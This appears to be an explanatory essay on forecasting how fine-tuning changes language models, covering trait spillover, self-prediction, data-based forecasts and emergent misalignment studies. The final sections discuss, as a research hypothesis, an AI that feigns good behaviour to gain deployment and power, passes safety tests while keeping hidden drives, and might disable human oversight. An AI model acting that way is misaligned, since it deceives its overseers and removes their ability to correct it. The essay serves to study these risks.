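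The loss-usefulness account makes no prediction about combining two invented facts, because the models could have lowered their loss on the 450 worked examples either by combining facts or by memorizing the answers. A stricter reader would call the account wrong, since learning to combine facts would have helped. If usefulness were defined more narrowly, to count only fine-tuning, the account would also be wrong about the hidden city and about combining an invented fact with a known one.

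Simple weights might be scored "right" again for two invented facts, since the theory implies that the model will fail without identity statements. The theory would then have to explain why Llama's extensive exposure to the word "Hay" in training did not have the same effect as those statements.

The view in the last column is right whenever the models succeeded and wrong whenever they failed or were unreliable, so predicting success every time would have produced the same record. The bird names are the only case where this view offered something the others lacked, and even there "right" is a generous score, because the view also allowed for the collector.

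## How well generalization can be forecast now

Anyone who fills in such a table already knows the results, but since 2025 several teams have tried to forecast what training will do to a model before they train it. Most study tendencies such as flattery or power-seeking rather than reversed facts or hidden cities.

### Twenty-four traits and their side effects

In October 2026, Hunter and colleagues published a systematic test of 24 traits, including cooperation, risk-taking, sycophancy (agreeing with users too readily) and claiming to be sentient. They strengthened one trait at a time and measured spillover, their term for the side effects on the other traits.

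They had four ways of strengthening a trait:

- a system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation
- eight worked examples in the prompt
- fine-tuning on 50 answers that showed the trait
- reinforcement learning that rewarded answers for showing the trait

The models were Qwen3.5-9B, a chatbot, its base version, and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. Another language model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for the trait in question. Near the ends of such a scale, a small change in the score can reflect a large change in behaviour, so the team converted each score s with the formula

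logit(s) = ln((s + 0.5) / (100.5 − s))

A rise from 50 to 60 then counts as 0.40, and a rise from 89 to 99 as 2.14. The spillover from trait A to trait B is

(average logit for B after strengthening A − average logit for B before) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of B's logits across the test questions and the versions of the model. Fine-tuning models to claim sentience raised their self-preservation by 1.10, or a little over one standard deviation. Fine-tuning for cooperation made models more willing to help users harm someone, by 0.84, and less agreeable, by 0.52. Research on human personality would have predicted the opposite on both counts.

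To score a forecast, the team used rank correlation. Put all the pairs of traits in order of their forecast spillover, then in order of their measured spillover. If there are n pairs and no ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's positions on the two lists. Identical orders give 1, unrelated orders give about 0, and opposite orders give −1. With four pairs, a forecast that swaps the top two and the bottom two scores 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. The measure ignores size, so a forecast that made every effect ten times too large could still score 1.

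These were the scores for forecasting the spillover of fine-tuning:

| Basis of the forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The same fine-tuning on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt for the same trait | 0.58 |
| The average effect of fine-tuning for other traits | 0.58 |
| Reinforcement learning for the same trait | 0.42 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts | 0.21 to 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on answers chosen to show no trait in particular | 0.34 |
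| The model's own forecasts | 0.24 |
| The spillover in the opposite direction, from B to A | 0.18 |

Using a system prompt in place of training takes little compute, and it predicted the results of training fairly well. Examples in the prompt were much less reliable. Their predictions of the spillover from fine-tuning scored 0.67 in the base version of Qwen but only 0.16 in the chatbot made from it.

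The method in the third row ignores the trait being trained. To forecast how training for cooperation will affect power-seeking, for example, it averages the effects on power-seeking of training for all the other traits. It still did as well as the system prompts and much better than Claude. Hunter and colleagues call this average effect drift. In the Qwen chatbot, drift mostly moved the model back towards its base version, as if almost any fine-tuning undid some of the chatbot's earlier training.

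### Forecasts with and without a theory

Claude could read the test questions and scoring instructions but not the results. In most conditions, the researchers also told it to assume a particular theory, while in two conditions it had no theory and used its own judgement. Some of the theories closely resemble explanations of the reversal curse and the hidden cities: that training finds the simplest feature that fits the data, that a model infers an unstated persona or value and applies it everywhere, that traits are directions in a model's internal activity, and the persona selection model.

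No theory clearly beat that judgement. The two conditions without a theory and one of the theories scored about 0.34 to 0.35, and repeated runs of one theory-free condition ranged from 0.29 to 0.35. The theory that did as well holds that traits pass from the model that wrote the training answers to the model trained on them, and that spillover is broad and nonspecific. This is close to a description of drift, which may be why the theory did no worse.

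One reason is probably that the theories are too vague to settle particular cases. Suppose fine-tuning for cooperation makes a model more like a cooperative character. That character could be a kind person who refuses to help with a crime, or a pushover who helps with anything. The increase in harmful compliance suggests the pushover, but the models also became more punitive, which doesn't fit a pushover very well. A forecaster would have had to choose the character before predicting the results, as with the antique bird names.

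The theories may still be useful, because Claude had probably read about most of them in training and its unaided judgement may already have drawn on them. Claude also made one set of forecasts for all three models, whose measured spillover agreed at only about 0.69. No single set could have been perfect for all three, though one could have scored well above 0.35. Claude also never had measurements of fine-tuned models, such as drift and the other models' results.

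The 0.71 may also somewhat overstate how similarly the models generalize. All three learned from the same answers, and an answer written to show one trait inevitably hints at others. Some of the agreement may therefore come from the text rather than from a shared way of generalizing. Hunter and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the two. They also ran each combination only once.

### Training a model to forecast itself

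When Hunter and colleagues asked the models whether fine-tuning for one trait would raise, lower or have no effect on another, the models got the direction right 60% of the time, and Claude got it right 64%. At least without practice, models evidently have little special ability to predict how training will change them.

A 2026 Anthropic Fellows study trained a model to predict how fine-tuning would change its answers. The study used 100 areas of advice, such as careers and finance, each with a set of slightly harmful answers. It fine-tuned a copy of the model on one area and recorded the copy's answers to questions about another. It then put examples from the first area and a question from the second in the original model's prompt, and trained the model to give the copy's answer. For example, after reading bad career advice, the model had to predict that the copy would tell someone to put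 all their money in the stock market.

This extra training was necessary because fine-tuning a model on harmful advice can make it misbehave on other subjects even when putting the same advice in the prompt does not.

Half of the areas were used for training and half for testing. A judge rated how harmful the predicted and actual answers were, and the prediction error was the typical gap between the two ratings. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, beat three baselines, even on areas it hadn't trained on. One baseline was the same model without this training. The other two used answers from real fine-tuned copies, but one ignored the area the copy had trained on and the other ignored the area of the question.

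A 500-million-weight model did worse than both baselines built from real answers. At that size, the choice of training area hardly changed the copies' answers, so there was little to forecast. A 14-billion-weight model did fairly well on a different set of trivial preferences. For example, a copy trained to answer that it wants to be an artist might also answer that it handles stress with creative activities.

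A person could have guessed most of these results, so the researchers looked for surprising cases, including famous people described only by harmless facts and 50 pairs of datasets for the reversal curse. In each pair, one dataset went from, say, a word to its meaning, and the other went the opposite way. But the researchers couldn't reproduce surprising generalization in any model of up to 14 billion parameters, so they couldn't test the method properly. They suspect the models were too small.

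Model size is a plausible explanation for the result on famous people but an odd one for reversal, because the reversal curse also appears in much smaller models. If training in one direction had no effect on the other, the model showed the curse, and a forecaster should have predicted no change. The study gives no separate score for the reversal pairs, so it is unclear whether its method would have predicted the curse, which is half of the two-sided test.

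The method can fail. For example, a small model fine-tuned to use old German place names, such as Danzig, began to name Poland as the country that suffers most from aggression and Germany as an aggressor. The forecasting model had predicted Belgium and Montenegro instead.

Another difficulty is that practice at forecasting changes the forecaster. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models to predict their own behaviour, the training made that behaviour more like that of other models. On one test, this improved even the predictions of a method that used only the other models' average behaviour.

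### Reading the training data first

Other methods start from the data. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) studied how far a single new fact spreads. They wrote 1,320 short texts, each built around one of 12 keywords. One text claimed that people associate joy with the colour vermilion. After 20 to 40 updates on that text, a model also began to call sand and polluted water vermilion.

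The amount of spread depended on the probability the model assigned to the keyword in that text before training. The word spread to unrelated statements on the same theme if that probability was below about 1 in 1,000, and hardly spread otherwise. The pattern held in three model families.

The model has to change more in total to learn a rarer word, which may be why more of the change affects other sentences. The starting loss is 9.2 for a word with a probability of 1 in 10,000, compared with 4.6 for one at 1 in 100. The size of a single update doesn't explain the effect, because the slope, p − 1, is almost the same at both probabilities. The threshold works as a forecasting rule, but there is no agreed explanation for it.

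Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tried to simulate training. They averaged a model's internal activity over the training examples and added the average to the untrained model while it answered test questions. The examples looked harmless but shifted the model's preferences when it trained on them:

| Favourite named by Qwen3-14B | Before training | Forecast | After training |
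|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for the panda and the UK are good. The one for Reagan gets the direction right but misses most of the effect, and the one for New York is completely wrong. The forecasts also depend on the strength of the added activity. Wang and colleagues chose the strength that gave the best result, so these aren't strictly forecasts.

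Two other studies suggest that a model's internal activity before training can help predict the effects of that training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that activity on the test questions could predict how well aligned the model's answers to them would be after narrow fine-tuning. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) looked for concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones in a training set. The method flagged Dolci, a widely used dataset, and models trained on it did become easier to trick into breaking their rules.

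*Alignment Forecasting* by Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) contains the largest collection of forecasts, with more than 5,000 questions about whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will significantly increase one of 16 faults, such as deception or sycophancy. For the final test, the team held out the five most capable models and some of the datasets, so forecasters had to extrapolate from weaker models to stronger ones.

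The team measured how often a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen case where the fault increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models forecasting their own training scored 0.45. A much simpler statistical formula scored 0.80. Most of its accuracy came from two of its four inputs, which were how often each fault had increased in earlier experiments and a language model's rating of how broadly the dataset encouraged bad behaviour.

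The formula's Brier score was 0.134. The fault increased in about 22% of the test cases and 25% of the earlier ones, so a forecaster who always forecast 25% would have scored about 0.174. The formula was clearly better, but it reduced the error by less than a quarter. Given the same four inputs, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the formula but scored 0.206, worse than always forecasting 25%.

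Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found an unusually regular pattern in how far a fault spreads. They fine-tuned five models on bad advice about one subject, such as medicine, then measured bad advice about that subject and about others, such as home repairs. If z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1, then

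z(bad advice on the new subject) ≈ α + β × z(bad advice on the trained subject)

For each pair of subjects, roughly the same α and β fitted different models and training settings. The team left out one model at a time and forecast its results from the others. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the average, the median score was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. There were exceptions, such as one pair of subjects where β was 0.16 for OLMo 3 and between 0.39 and 0.66 for the other four models.

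This method needs a measurement on the trained subject after training, so it can forecast how far a fault will spread but not whether it will appear. It also suggests a way to limit the spread. In all ten pairs of subjects, β for unsafe advice was lower when Mukherjee and colleagues changed only the last three layers than when they changed the first three.

Loss is easier to forecast than generalization. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* by Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), language models were given the first fifth of a training run and forecast the rest. On smooth loss curves, the best model's forecasts had about two-thirds less error than a forecast that repeated the last value. But a loss forecast is little help in predicting generalization. As Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) point out in *You Are What You Eat*, two networks can perform equally well on the training data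 but compute their answers in different ways, and so generalize differently.

### From weak forecasts to hidden motives

Some researchers make a similar point about motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes three kinds of AI that could do equally well in training. One wants reward for its own sake. Another wants long-term power and earns reward so that developers will deploy it. The third has a collection of habits that each happen to earn reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the three could behave very differently once deployed, and that the second might then try to disable human oversight.

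Since all three motives fit the training data, the data alone can't show which one a developer has produced. That also depends on factors such as which motive is simplest to represent and what the model retains from pretraining. Similarly, a model that memorizes thousands of distances and one that infers the city is Paris can both fit the same data. If researchers can't forecast how training on cooperative answers will affect a model's willingness to cause harm, the argument goes, they aren't justified in concluding that a model wants to help because it was trained on helpful answers. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* predicts that such forecasts will become harder as training relies more on long tasks that leave AIs free to do unexpected things.

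The reply is that careful measurement can stand in for a theory. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith argues for a "behavioral science" of AI, in which researchers would test models on huge numbers of safe inputs and record how different kinds of training change their behaviour. People already judge each other mostly by behaviour. Carlsmith is confident that a good friend wouldn't commit murder, even though he has never seen the friend have the chance. On this view, a developer can find out what a training method will do by trying it on similar models.

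The results support the argument about theory. Claude did no better with a theory than without one, and both its forecasts and the models' own did worse than drift, which ignores what the training was meant to teach. But Chen and colleagues' formula did much better than chance without using data from any model trained on the test datasets, so the results don't support the stronger claim that training data reveal almost nothing about what a model will do.

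The best forecasts of spillover came from giving other models the same training. Chen and colleagues found that language models scored between 0.57 and 0.64 at forecasting spillover on their own, and between 0.72 and 0.76 when shown how weaker models had changed after fine-tuning on the same data. Results from a single weaker model gave most of the improvement. This approach would have worked very well for the reversal curse, because the smallest GPT-3 failed in the same way as the largest. It would have been less reliable for latent facts. A developer who had fine-tuned all of Gemma's layers on the hidden cities task would have wrongly forecast that GPT-3.5 would fail.

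Measurement is a limited predictor even for ordinary traits. A rank correlation of 0.71 accounts for only about half of the variation in the rankings, and two of the three models used to calculate it were versions of the same model. The training method also has to match. Results from reinforcement learning for a trait predicted the spillover from fine-tuning with a correlation of only 0.42, so a developer would need to repeat something close to the real training process on the smaller models.

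The problem is more basic for motives, because all of these studies measured answers to questions, and an AI that behaved well in order to gain power later could give the same answers as one that meant well. *From personas to intentions* warns that training might improve a model's results on safety tests without changing its underlying drives. If similar models had the same hidden motive, they would all pass the tests, and their agreement would make developers more confident in the wrong conclusion.

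Carlsmith calls this difficulty "generalization without room for mistakes". The behaviour that matters most is what an AI does when it has a real chance to cause a catastrophe, and nobody can safely give it that chance as a test. Tests on smaller models can't fully replace this one, because those models may not be capable enough for the opportunity to be real. So although measurements on similar models can give a developer a fair idea of whether a round of fine-tuning will make a chatbot more sycophantic, they can't yet forecast comparably well whether a much more capable model would disable its own oversight.
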